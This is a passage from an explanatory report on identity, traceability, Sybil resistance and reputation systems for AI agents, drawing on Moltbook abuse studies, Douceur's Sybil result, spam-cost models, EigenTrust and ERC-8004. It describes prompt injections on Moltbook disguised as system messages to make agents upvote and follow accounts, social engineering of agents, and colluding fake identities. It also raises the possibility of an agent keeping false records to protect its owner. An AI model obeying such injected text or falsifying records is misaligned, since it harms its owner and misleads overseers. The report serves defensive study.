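An investigator could then look for where the request for a cheap seat was lost. If the user's agent never passed on a price limit, the fault is probably with that agent. If it did and the agency's agent still asked for business class, the agency is probably responsible. If the agency asked for the cheapest seat and the airline sold it a different one, the user should complain to the airline.

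An agent might keep false records to protect its owner, so the design doesn't rely on the agent alone. The airline's system would record the request as it arrived, and an independent service would store important records in a public log that nobody can change unnoticed. But the airline could refuse to keep records, or all the companies involved could agree on a false story. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't solve either problem.

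The idea is still at an early stage. Two individuals wrote the September draft, which has no official status as a standard. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on the subject in May 2026. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session with that name took place at the IETF meeting in San Francisco, held from 14 to 20 November. Such sessions, called Birds of a Feather, help participants decide whether a topic needs its own working group.

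### What linked records reveal about people

Flanagan, who wrote about the San Francisco meeting in December, worries about what these records would reveal about the people agents work for. A browsing history shows which websites someone visited, but an agent's records can also show what the person wanted, what limits they had and which decisions they were willing to hand over. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because of a disability, who are looking for affordable housing, or who want a new contract without their current clients finding out. An agent's identifier needn't name the user, but different services that see the same identifier may be able to work out who the user is.

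Kühlewind and Birkholz take this objection seriously, noting that a public log entry shows that a conversation took place and when it did, even if the log contains only a hash of the conversation. The shared trace number can reveal roughly how big a job was, and the list of earlier participants sent with each request can reveal who took part.

They suggest several remedies. Participants could keep the content of conversations out of the log and encrypt the trace numbers so that only an auditor can read them. Each service could get a different identifier, as in Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, and a company could replace the list of earlier participants with a meaningless code before passing a request to another company.

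These measures would make it much harder for two shops to link their records of the same customer. Someone would still have to keep the list that connects codes to people, because otherwise nobody could trace a harmful agent. That list would attract attackers. Moltbook failed to protect even its users' email addresses, and a registry of agents could hold far more sensitive information. Dividing the data between several organisations would limit the damage from a single break-in but slow investigations.

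### Could agent IDs become a means of control?

A government that decides which agents get an ID can also decide who may use an agent. If banks, shops and public services accepted only registered agents, withdrawing an agent's registration could cut its owner off from much of the internet at once. The danger is greater if the issuer has to certify that an agent is safe. To do so properly, it might need to examine the agent's instructions and memory, which could include details of its owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships.

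Escrow offers some protection where courts are independent. But in a country where judges approve any court order the police ask for, the authorities could use the registry to find the person whose agent posted a critical article, just as the workshop uses it to find a fraudulent seller.

Requiring IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments would reduce this risk. Personal agents would need little more than an ordinary account, and the authorities could obtain their owners' data only with a court order. This would protect most private activity, and GLEIF's company credentials would suit this system well. But a fraudulent company could claim that its agent was a personal one. Shops could refuse large orders from agents without a company credential, but they would turn away some honest private customers.

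Hadfield and colleagues prefer to base ID requirements on what an agent is doing. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and agents could similarly need an ID to move large sums, rent AI chips or order biological materials, but not to read a web page. This limit is sensible if services keep to it, but once an ID is easy to ask for, many may ask for one without good reason, and a system that is officially voluntary could become hard to avoid.

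### What about people who don't register?

Criminals are unlikely to register their agents under their own names. Supporters of IDs can reply that the system is still useful because others can treat unregistered agents with more caution. The workshop could refuse to pay in advance any seller that lacks a valid identifier. A fraudster would then have to either register and risk being traced, or give up advance payments.

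This works only where an agent needs something from a party that checks, so it doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer. Hadfield and colleagues point out that agents shut out of ordinary payment systems could turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that AI companies train their agents not to use cryptocurrencies without explicit human instruction, but someone who runs their own model could remove that training.

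Criminals could also register under a false name or take over someone else's agent. If they took over an agent, an investigation would lead to the victim. If the services involved had kept the records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, those records might help the victim show that the harmful instruction came from elsewhere.

It isn't clear that any country's law yet requires agents in general to carry an ID. Hadfield and colleagues don't cite such a law, and they argue that their system needs no new legislation or government body because companies could build it from existing standards. Some existing rules do apply to particular uses of agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on company accounts, and the EU's second payment services directive require financial transactions to be authorised and traceable to someone. A bank therefore already has a reason to ask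 who is behind an agent that tries to move money, though a forum like Moltbook may have little reason to do so.

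## What can keep out fake identities, spam and manipulation?

Suppose a fraudster sets up a fake cable supplier and wants the bicycle workshop to trust it. The fraudster creates 200 more agents that all recommend the supplier on a public forum. Each agent has its own key pair, so all the recommendations have valid signatures. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by controlling many identities that look independent.

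Key pairs don't prevent such attacks, because an ordinary computer can generate a million pairs in minutes. Ramil and colleagues describe a Sybil swarm as a set of individually valid identities, so the workshop could check all 200 signatures and find nothing wrong. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), fake agents can also create a false consensus or distort any other process that treats the number of agents as a signal.

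### Douceur's result

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave the attack its name and showed that a large network can't rule it out without a trusted authority, except under unrealistic conditions.

The argument separates entities, which are the parties that exist, from identities, which are the names they present. It assumes a network that favors the defender, where every message reaches everyone within a limited time and nobody can break the cryptography. In this network, a hash of a public key is an identity that nobody can forge and that lasts from one conversation to the next. But it doesn't show that two identities belong to different entities.

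Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them. The only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are distinct is to do something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present at least ρ identities. The puzzle has to be easy enough for an agent on a cheap laptop, so someone with 500 times its computing power can pass as 500 agents.
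- If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can present any number of identities, because it can reuse the same computer for each test.
- If *q* existing members can vouch for a newcomer, then *q* colluding attackers can admit as many fakes as they like.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers per newcomer, that makes 100 identities.

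To avoid all of this, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all identities at the same time, and each identity would need more participants to vouch for it than there are attackers. AI agents are far from meeting these conditions, since some run on phones and others in data centres, and they join at different times.

The result does not rule out defences that limit the number of fakes or rely on an authority. However, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for an authority to make sure each entity gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive.

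### How many people were behind Moltbook's agents?

In Moltbook's exposed database, researchers found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or some 88 agents per owner. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could have registered millions of agents with a simple script because the site didn't limit registrations.

The average of 88 agents per owner doesn't describe a typical owner. A few people with scripts may have created most of the agents. HOL's developer guide, *Moltbook Registration*, explains that a new agent remained "pending" until a human claimed it, so many agents may also have had no recorded owner. Owning 88 agents isn't necessarily an attack, since each might do a different job, but it becomes one when other agents count the 88 agents' votes or recommendations as independent.

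In June 2026, Moltbook listed 206,839 of its 2,895,874 registered agents, only 7%, as "human-verified". The label appears to refer to the claiming process, so it showed that someone controlled an email address and an X account, but not who that person was or whether the agent was really an AI. The figure counts agents, so it can't be used to work out how many people verified them.

### What the abuse studies found

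*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts by about 39,500 accounts from Moltbook's first 17 days. The model labelled 18.28% of the posts harmful. About 70% of those were in a "manipulative" category that included flattery and appeals to fear. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category. The figure for malicious posts, 1.48%, is more reliable because a security specialist reviewed those posts, which included scams, attempts to steal login details and instructions to install untrusted software.

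Two accounts, probably run by the same person, produced 7,179 of the harmful posts on 31 January. One of them published 4,999 posts in a single minute. A prompt injection disguised as a system message appeared in 1,884 of the 7,179 posts and was meant to make other agents upvote posts and follow accounts.

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 44,376 early posts and found that the harmful share peaked at 66.71% in the hour from 16:00 on 31 January. The flood of 4,999 posts, which appeared at 16:06, probably explains this peak. One operator with a script could thus make it look as if the whole community had turned hostile.

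Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched for keywords and patterns typical of attacks in 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the first nine days. They found 15,915 instances, of which 61.5% were what they call API injection, 31.9% were social engineering (attempts to manipulate the reader by persuasion) and 3.7% were prompt injection. They conclude that social engineering works far better than prompt injection, but these percentages measure how often each type appeared, not how often it succeeded. A keyword search can also pick up posts that warn about attacks.

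They also found that attack posts had a mean score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for other posts. But the four highest-scoring posts, all of which the researchers classed as social engineering, had about 2.8 million points between them. Even if all 15,915 attacks had been posts, these four would have made up more than half of their total score. The scores are also doubtful, because Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data for the same days contains no upvote counts nearly as high. The difference in comments, 8.0 per attack post against 3.8 for others, is smaller but more believable.

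Zhang and colleagues also looked for accounts run by the same operator and found at least one sign of coordination in 3,734 agents (13.7%). The clearest case was an identical cryptocurrency message posted 2,411 times under 136 names. The 13.7% figure probably overestimates the share of fake identities, because one of the signs was an agent replying to itself, which needs only one account. However, the search would have missed an operator who varied the names, wording and timing.

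Political manipulation was less common. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify 673,127 posts, and two experts checked a sample of 800. The model labelled 1% of all posts, and 42% of political posts, as political propaganda. Only 1,402 of 93,714 agents wrote any, and 50 agents wrote about half of it. Of the comments under these posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda. This is mildly reassuring, although comments don't show whether agents remembered the posts or acted on them elsewhere.

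### Why spam is more dangerous to agents than to people

A spam advert usually wastes a few seconds of a person's time, but an agent may treat a sentence in it as an instruction, because the agent receives both its owner's wishes and strangers' posts as text. If the agent has access to email, files or a payment account, it can act on that instruction before its owner has seen the post. Joining Moltbook even involves following instructions from web pages.

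Moderators also have almost no time to step in before agents respond to a post. Zhang and colleagues found that the median time to a post's first comment was 16 seconds. Many agents run on the same few models, so wording that deceives one may deceive thousands of others. An agent can also save what it has read and act on it days later, after moderators have deleted the post.

Fake accounts can influence agents without giving them any instructions. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes a thread on a Moltbook-like forum in which the opening post didn't ask for private information, but early replies included details such as names, employers and health information. Other agents then began to disclose similar details. A spammer who controlled the first few replies could set that example on purpose.

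How much damage this has done on Moltbook is unknown. 10a Labs measured what agents were exposed to, not whether they obeyed. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 4.9% of responses to attacks were compliant and 7.5% were defensive, but an agent that agrees in a comment may not have carried out the request.

### When does a fake identity pay for itself?

Many defences try to make a fake identity cost more than it earns. Suppose that a spam account earns *r* per hour and survives for *t* hours before moderators remove it. To open the account, the spammer needs a resource such as a phone number, which costs *K* and can support *m* accounts. Each account also has a separate cost *c*, for example for an email address. If the spammer uses every number fully, spamming is profitable when

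r × t > K/m + c

*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows that designers can badly overestimate the cost of an attack if they ignore *m*. The paper uses published prices from 2013–14 for Google accounts. A verification code for one account cost $0.14. A SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and spammers used one number for at least five accounts. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA added $0.0057 per account.

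Now suppose that each account earns $0.02 an hour and lasts five hours, so it brings in $0.10:

| How the spammer verifies accounts | Cost per account | Profit per account | Profit on 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code each | $0.1457 | −$0.0457 | −$457 |
| SIM card at $0.42 for five accounts | $0.0897 | $0.0103 | $103 |
| SIM card at $0.14 for five accounts | $0.0337 | $0.0663 | $663 |

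Spammers could make money with either SIM card, although a designer who considered only the first row would expect them to give up. The site could remove accounts sooner. With the more expensive card, the spammer breaks even after about four and a half hours, so removal within four hours would turn the profit into a loss. With the cheaper card, the site would have to remove the account within about 1.7 hours.

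It could also limit the number of accounts per phone number. A limit of three would raise the cost with the more expensive card to $0.1457, the same as with a code, but the limit would have to be one for the cheaper card. The prices are too old to show what an attack costs today, and the earnings are invented, but the same calculation works with current figures.

### Fees and deposits

A registration fee stops spammers who earn very little from each account, and it works best when every account has to pay it. In Maleki and colleagues' example with the more expensive SIM card, charging an extra cent per account costs a spammer with 60 accounts $0.60 and an honest user $0.01. Adding a cent to the price of verification codes also costs the honest user $0.01, but it costs the spammer nothing, because the spammer buys SIM cards instead.

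Fees don't deter anyone who expects to gain more than the fee. If a fake supplier can collect a €520 advance, a €5 fee is worth paying as long as more than one in 104 fake suppliers succeeds. A fee high enough to prevent this would keep out hobbyists, people in poorer countries and anyone without a suitable means of payment. It would also be a nuisance for businesses that start a new agent for every small task.

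A deposit is fairer to honest users, who get it back. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats Sybil-resistant identity for agents as an unsolved problem and lists deposits as one possible foundation for it. A spammer's expected cost depends on the chance of getting caught. With a €10 deposit and a 60% chance of losing it, the expected cost is €6. Somebody also has to decide who forfeits the money, and a dishonest competitor could file false complaints.

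### Computational work

A site can instead ask each newcomer to solve a puzzle. In Douceur's version, the newcomer has to find numbers that, combined with a random value from the site, produce a hash whose binary form ends in a certain number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the average work, but the site can check the answer with a single calculation.

This slows down someone who wants a million accounts on one computer, but does little against an attacker who has a warehouse of computers or has broken into other people's. Maleki and colleagues cite research on email by Laurie and Clayton, which concluded that such puzzles wouldn't stop spam. Any puzzle hard enough to deter spammers with hijacked machines would also burden legitimate senders. Agents on phones and other small devices are the most likely to be shut out.

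If agents solve a puzzle only at registration, an attacker can also solve puzzles one after another and keep all the identities. Sites can require new puzzles at regular intervals, but honest agents then have to keep solving them too.

### Limits per owner

If Moltbook had allowed each owner ten agents, its 17,000 owners could have registered at most 170,000, about a ninth of the actual number. Such a limit stops casual mass registration, but it also restricts companies with good reasons to run hundreds of agents, so a site would probably need exceptions for them.

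The limit is only as strong as the check on owners. If an owner needs only an email address and an X account, a spammer can buy more of both. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a person or company that has passed an identity check, with a cryptographic proof to keep the details private. This would make it far more expensive to register extra owners, but fraudsters could still set up shell companies or pay other people to register. It would also shut out people without accepted documents.

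Relaxing a limit can make attacks much cheaper. Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides its users' locations, restricts how many of its servers can share one internet address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight, partly because addresses were scarce. Maleki and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need 938 servers to control a quarter of those in a certain role. Running that many would take 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one. The attacker's total cost fell by between 8% and 72%, depending on the cost of an address relative to that of running a server. These figures come from a model, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the change.

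### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account belongs to a living human who has no other account, ideally without revealing that person's name. Some systems use biometrics, such as eye scans, and others use people's social connections. Another approach is the pseudonym party, where people gather in person to receive a credential. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, which meets Douceur's requirement that all the tests happen at once.

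*Toward Web 4.0* points out that biometric and social proofs don't work for agents, which have no body and cost almost nothing to copy. A site can still ask an agent's owner for proof, but this limits only the number of owners, so the site also has to limit the number of agents per owner.

Personhood checks would stop one spammer from posing as 10,000 owners. They would exclude people who can't travel to a meeting or don't want to hand over biometric data, and a company such as Keller Cables would need a separate process because it isn't a person. Spammers could get around the checks, mainly by buying or renting credentials from real people. The checks also wouldn't stop an owner who uses a single agent to spread scams.

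### Hardware-anchored identity

Many computers and security keys contain a chip with a manufacturer-certified secret key that is very hard to copy. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes allowing each such device only one identity in a given registry, so that 1,000 identities would require 1,000 devices. If a suitable security key cost €25, for example, the 1,000 devices would cost €25,000. Drake is connected with 1id.com, which issues identities of this kind. The proposal is a draft with no official status as a standard, and it was due to expire on 24 November.

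The proposal has five levels of trust. Computers with a built-in security chip are at the top, followed by portable security keys and the secure areas of some processors. Virtual chips, which are software imitations on rented cloud computers, rank below these. Whoever runs the cloud computer can create as many virtual chips as they like, so the chips offer no protection against a dishonest operator. Agents with only a software key are at the bottom.

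An honest agent in the cloud may therefore rank below a fraudster's agent on a laptop. Drake acknowledges that hardware alone doesn't make an agent trustworthy, and lets agents at the bottom level join and build up a record. The link between a device and its identity is permanent, which stops a spammer from registering the same device again under a new name. But it would also stop someone who bought a used computer from registering a new agent with it.

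An attacker with enough money can buy devices in bulk, and the same device can support an identity in each of several registries. The scheme also depends on the manufacturers. Douceur pointed out in 2002 that keys built into devices rely on a trusted agency, even if users don't think of it as one.

### Invitations and vouching

A network can also admit only agents that existing members recommend. This keeps out strangers running scripts, but also honest newcomers who don't know any members. Douceur identified the weakness of this approach. If three members can admit a newcomer, a fraudster needs to get only three agents accepted, and those three can then admit any number of others.

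Some defences look at which agents vouch for which others. A fraudster who runs 200 agents can have them all vouch for one another, but they may have few links to honest members. The system can limit the number of agents it accepts through those links. This assumes that honest members are careful about whom they vouch for, which is doubtful for agents that respond helpfully to any polite request.

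*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) describes a system with additional checks. Both agents must sign a record of each dealing, and an ordinary member needs endorsements from at least three fields of business to avoid a heavy penalty. The software also looks for groups of agents that share nearly all their endorsers. If an owner's agent breaks the rules, the violation also counts against that owner's later agents. A determined fraudster could still operate in three fields or register through another person. The thresholds are rules of thumb from a small system, and nobody yet knows how well they work against attacks.

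### Rate limits and content filters

Rate limits are easy to implement and would have stopped the flood of 4,999 posts in one minute. A copy of Moltbook's rules on Smithery, a directory of tools for agents, lists limits of one post every 30 minutes and 50 comments an hour. But the limits apply to each agent. An owner with 88 agents could still publish 4,224 posts a day, so rate limits need one of the other defences to restrict the number of accounts. They also inconvenience honest agents that have a lot to report, such as one that posts stock levels for a large warehouse.

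Moltbook's reverse CAPTCHA doesn't fill this gap, because a spammer with a fleet of agents already has a language model to solve it.

Content filters try to catch harmful posts regardless of who wrote them. They work well on copies, such as the cryptocurrency message that appeared 2,411 times. A scam is harder to catch when a language model rewords it thousands of times. 10a Labs also found malicious posts in ordinary discussions about trading and software, so a filter can't simply block certain topics.

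Because malicious posts are rare, even a good filter can remove more harmless posts than malicious ones. In 10a Labs' sample, a filter that caught 95% of malicious posts and wrongly removed 2% of the others would remove about 3,200 malicious posts and 4,500 harmless ones. It would still miss about 170 malicious posts, and any agent that read one could act on it. Many of the harmless posts removed might be warnings about scams, since these use much the same words as the scams. Human moderators could correct some errors, but they are slow compared with agents that respond within seconds.

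### Counting sources instead of accounts

All of these defences try to reduce the number of fake identities. The workshop could also give less weight to how many agents recommend something. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) focuses on how much new information each agent adds, so 200 recommendations based on the same web page would count as one.

It is hard to tell when this is the case. Two honest buyers who measured the same cable would report the same length, while a fraudster could describe one invented delivery in 200 different ways. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves that no method can always tell such cases apart using only the reports. The purchasing agent would have to ask where each recommendation came from, for example by requesting the order and a record of the payment. A fraudster could forge these too, but forging 200 consistent sets of records is much more work than writing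 200 sentences of praise.

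## Can reputation tell an agent whom to trust?

Suppose the bicycle workshop has thrown out the fraudster's fake recommendations and has only honest reports left of how suppliers treated other buyers. It now needs a reputation system, a method that turns records of past conduct into a guide to whom to trust. Such a system can help the workshop avoid suppliers that have cheated before, and suppliers that expect to be avoided for cheating have a reason not to cheat.

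### Why a lasting name can make honesty pay

Economists study the second effect with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Keller Cables can ship good cables or cheap substitutes, and the workshop can pay in full or invent a defect to get a discount. If both are honest, each gets a payoff of R. If both cheat, each gets P. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T and the other gets S. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, so each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual honesty to mutual cheating.

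Trading repeatedly can change this. Each side can follow the rule of being honest until the other cheats and then cheating for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each side gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if a side is impatient or doubts that there will be another order. The two options are then worth:

- Always honest: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- Cheating now: T + δP/(1 − δ)

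Honesty is at least as good as cheating if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.5. At δ = 0.8, honesty is worth 15 and cheating 9. At δ = 0.3, honesty is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4, so the threat of retaliation isn't enough to make honesty the better choice.

The threat works only if the workshop can recognise Keller Cables next time, which a lasting name makes possible. It also fails if both sides know which order will be the last. They would cheat on that one, so they would have no reason to be honest on the one before, and so on back to the first. Even above the threshold, honesty is possible but not certain, because two agents that each expect the other to cheat will both keep cheating.

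### When two agents meet only once

The workshop may buy from a supplier just once, and then it can't retaliate. Cooperation can still survive through indirect reciprocity, in which agents treat others well if those others have treated third parties well. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that this requires

q > c/b

where q is the chance of knowing another agent's reputation, c is the cost of a good turn to the giver and b is its benefit to the receiver.

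Suppose agents help everyone except those they know to be cheats, and let q be the fraction of an agent's future partners that know how it behaves. An honest agent pays c and receives b. A cheat pays nothing and receives b only from agents that haven't heard about it, so on average it gets (1 − q)b. Honesty earns more if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. If careful packing costs Keller Cables €10 and saves a buyer €40, honesty earns it more only when over a quarter of its future partners know how it behaves.

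*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that never meet the same partner twice. If every agent can see the full record of who helped whom, cooperation can last if δ is at least c/b. The same is true if agents instead see truthful public reports from those who received help. If agents know only about their own dealings, no self-interested agent has a reason to help.

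### What free names cost honest newcomers

So far, every agent has had to keep its name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out what happens when anyone can get a new name for free. In their model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

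If names are fixed, players can be honest with everyone, including newcomers, and punish only those who cheated in the previous round. This fails when players can freely change their names, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and get the same good treatment. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone ever cheats, but then a single troublemaker or typing error would end cooperation for everyone.

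What does work is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer has to be honest while established players sometimes take advantage of it, just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. A new supplier might have to ship before it gets paid, for example. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

If players stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the loss is 5.3%. The loss rises to 14.3% if they stay for only four. Over its whole stay, an honest player loses 1/(2 − α), or a little more than half the value of one honest round. This amount hardly depends on how long the player stays, so agents that exist only briefly lose the largest share to distrust.

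Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. They also found that dues should benefit the other side. By this reasoning, a discount from a new supplier is better than a small first order, which wastes some of the gains from trade. But a small order limits the workshop's loss if the supplier is a fraud.

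If each person can have only one pseudonym per community and can never replace it, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks such a pseudonym. Every honest player therefore gets one, and newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment before others cooperate with them. The players cooperate fully again, except when they punish mistakes.

This doesn't require anyone to reveal their name to the community. The applicant makes a new key pair, disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it to an intermediary under their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the disguised key. The applicant then removes the random number and is left with a valid signature on the original public key. The intermediary knows who has a pseudonym but not which one, unless it can guess from the timing.

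For AI agents, the intermediary would have to limit how many pseudonyms each owner can use. All of an owner's agents in one market would then share a reputation, which one careless agent could damage for the others.

### When a good name is worth cashing in

A good reputation brings larger orders, which also make cheating more profitable. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either protect its reputation or take the money customers have entrusted to it and start again.

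Suppose Keller Cables is holding €3,000 in advance payments. It expects future profits of €5,000 if it keeps its good name, or €3,500 if it starts again under a new one, which costs €100 to set up. Cheating is worth €3,000 + €3,500 − €100 = €6,400, which is €1,400 more than honesty, so the company's excellent record wouldn't protect its customers.

A deposit of more than €1,400, which Keller Cables would lose if it cheated, would make honesty the better choice. But Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also raise the cost of honest business, which can affect how much effort an agent puts into its work.

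### EigenTrust: weighting opinions by who holds them

An agent's reputation usually has to combine many opinions, and some of these deserve more weight than others. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), classical systems such as EigenTrust turn local scores from individual dealings into a global measure of trust. EigenTrust, which dates from the era of file-sharing networks, counts an agent's opinion for more if others trust that agent:

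t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t is the list of trust scores, which add up to 1. Each row of the table C shows how one agent divides its trust among the others. The small T swaps the rows and columns of C, so that each agent's score adds up the trust it receives. The list p contains the agents that the designers trust from the start, and a is the share of the score that always comes from p. Software starts with t = p and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

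Take the workshop, Keller Cables and two other dealers, X and Y. The designers trust the workshop and Keller Cables equally from the start, and set a to 0.2. The agents divide their trust like this:

| Trust given by | Workshop | Keller Cables | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Keller Cables | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

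The workshop and Keller Cables each end up with a score of 0.431, and X and Y with 0.069 each.

Now suppose that X and Y collude by giving all their trust to each other. In the first round, each gets 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.08. In the second round, they also pass these scores to each other, which raises each score to 0.131. Each eventually settles at 0.222, more than three times what it would be without collusion, while the workshop and Keller Cables drop to 0.278 each.

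The choice of a determines how much collusion pays:

| a | Score of X and of Y when honest | Score of X and of Y when colluding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.069 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.083 |

With a = 0, the colluders end up with all the trust, because honest agents pass them some in every round and they pass none back. Raising a limits this but makes the scores depend more on whom the designers chose to trust. If the workshop and Keller Cables had given X and Y no trust, the pair would have scored zero however much they praised each other. An honest newcomer that nobody has rated also scores zero.

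Nookplot, a social network for agents, uses the related PageRank formula, which Google developed to rank web pages. Its documentation describes how to copy the resulting scores to a public registry called ERC-8004.

### ERC-8004 in theory and in use

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a shared trust system for agents on Ethereum. It went live on 29 January 2026 and also runs on two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The design has three registries:

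- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that leads to a file with its name, description and addresses. The owner can transfer the token to someone else.
- The Reputation Registry lets clients post a number about an agent, with labels for what the number measures and an optional link to evidence.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator could, for example, repeat the job and lose a deposit if it reported the result falsely.

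Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation record on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working Validation Registry on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
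| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The only rule about who may post feedback is that owners and operators can't rate their own agents, and they can get around it by opening another wallet. One version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification requires an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance and limits scores to between 0 and 100. The registries that Xiong and colleagues studied have neither rule. Advance authorisation would have kept out strangers but also let agents avoid critical reviewers.

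Because the registry's summary is a plain average with no limit on scores, one record can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Honest reviewers also use incompatible scales under the same label, "review". Some rate agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a score of 4 may mean excellent or terrible.

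The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from a common source, but wallets that a company sets up for many honest customers could show the same pattern. The largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that still had feedback after the flagged reviews were removed, those reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

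The study doesn't show that anyone lost money because of a false score. Little money depended on the scores, since the median agent on Base with traceable payments had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of posting a record, and the ratio would grow if agents handled larger sums.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed rating scales, a median instead of an average, proof of a real transaction, and a limit on the combined influence of wallets with the same funder. A median is much harder to move than an average when an agent has hundreds of ratings, but rated agents had on average only two to seven records each, so a few fake ratings would often be enough to shift it. Proof of payment would raise the cost of faking a review, though an owner could still pay their own agent from a second wallet and get most of the money back.

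### Signed vouching chains

A vouching system lets each agent decide whom to trust based on its own position in the network, instead of giving every agent one public score. The Nexus Guard, a project that offers identities and encrypted messages for agents, has agents sign statements of trust that apply to a specific area, such as finance or software.

For example, the workshop might vouch for a neighbouring bicycle shop, which vouches for Keller Cables. The workshop's agent can follow this chain and verify both signatures. It gives a chain less weight than direct experience, and the chain breaks if the neighbour withdraws its statement. A thousand fake agents that praise one another have no effect on the workshop unless someone it trusts, directly or through others, vouches for one of them.

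The weakness is careless vouching, as in networks that admit members by invitation. Xiong and colleagues found 957 records labelled "miner-vouch" on Base, all positive, so the only useful information in such a record is who gave it. There is little evidence of how well vouching works in practice. The Nexus Guard reports just 54 registered agents. In its quick registration, the service sends new agents their private keys, so they have to trust it not to keep copies.

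### Do language models use reputations?

A game-theoretic condition shows what a rational agent could do, not what a language model will do. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, had 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents wrote assessments of their partners, gossiped about them and decided whom to stay in contact with. At the end of five runs, cooperation averaged:

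- 93% with reputations and gossip
- 90% with reputations only
- 46% with gossip only
- 9% with neither

Reputation clearly helped, although part of the effect may have come from letting agents avoid bad partners. The researchers also told some agents to care about the group, so a market of purely selfish agents might do worse.

Zhu and colleagues tested self-interested agents that never met the same partner twice. Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, and the other two did so 8% and 36% of the time. When agents could comment publicly on how each partner had treated them, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%. The researchers then added two colluding agents that always cheated, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

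Replacing the comments with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed on what the digits meant. ERC-8004 could have the same problem because reviewers choose their own labels and scales.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported much weaker results for reputation. It tested six models in four games and compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone cheats and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

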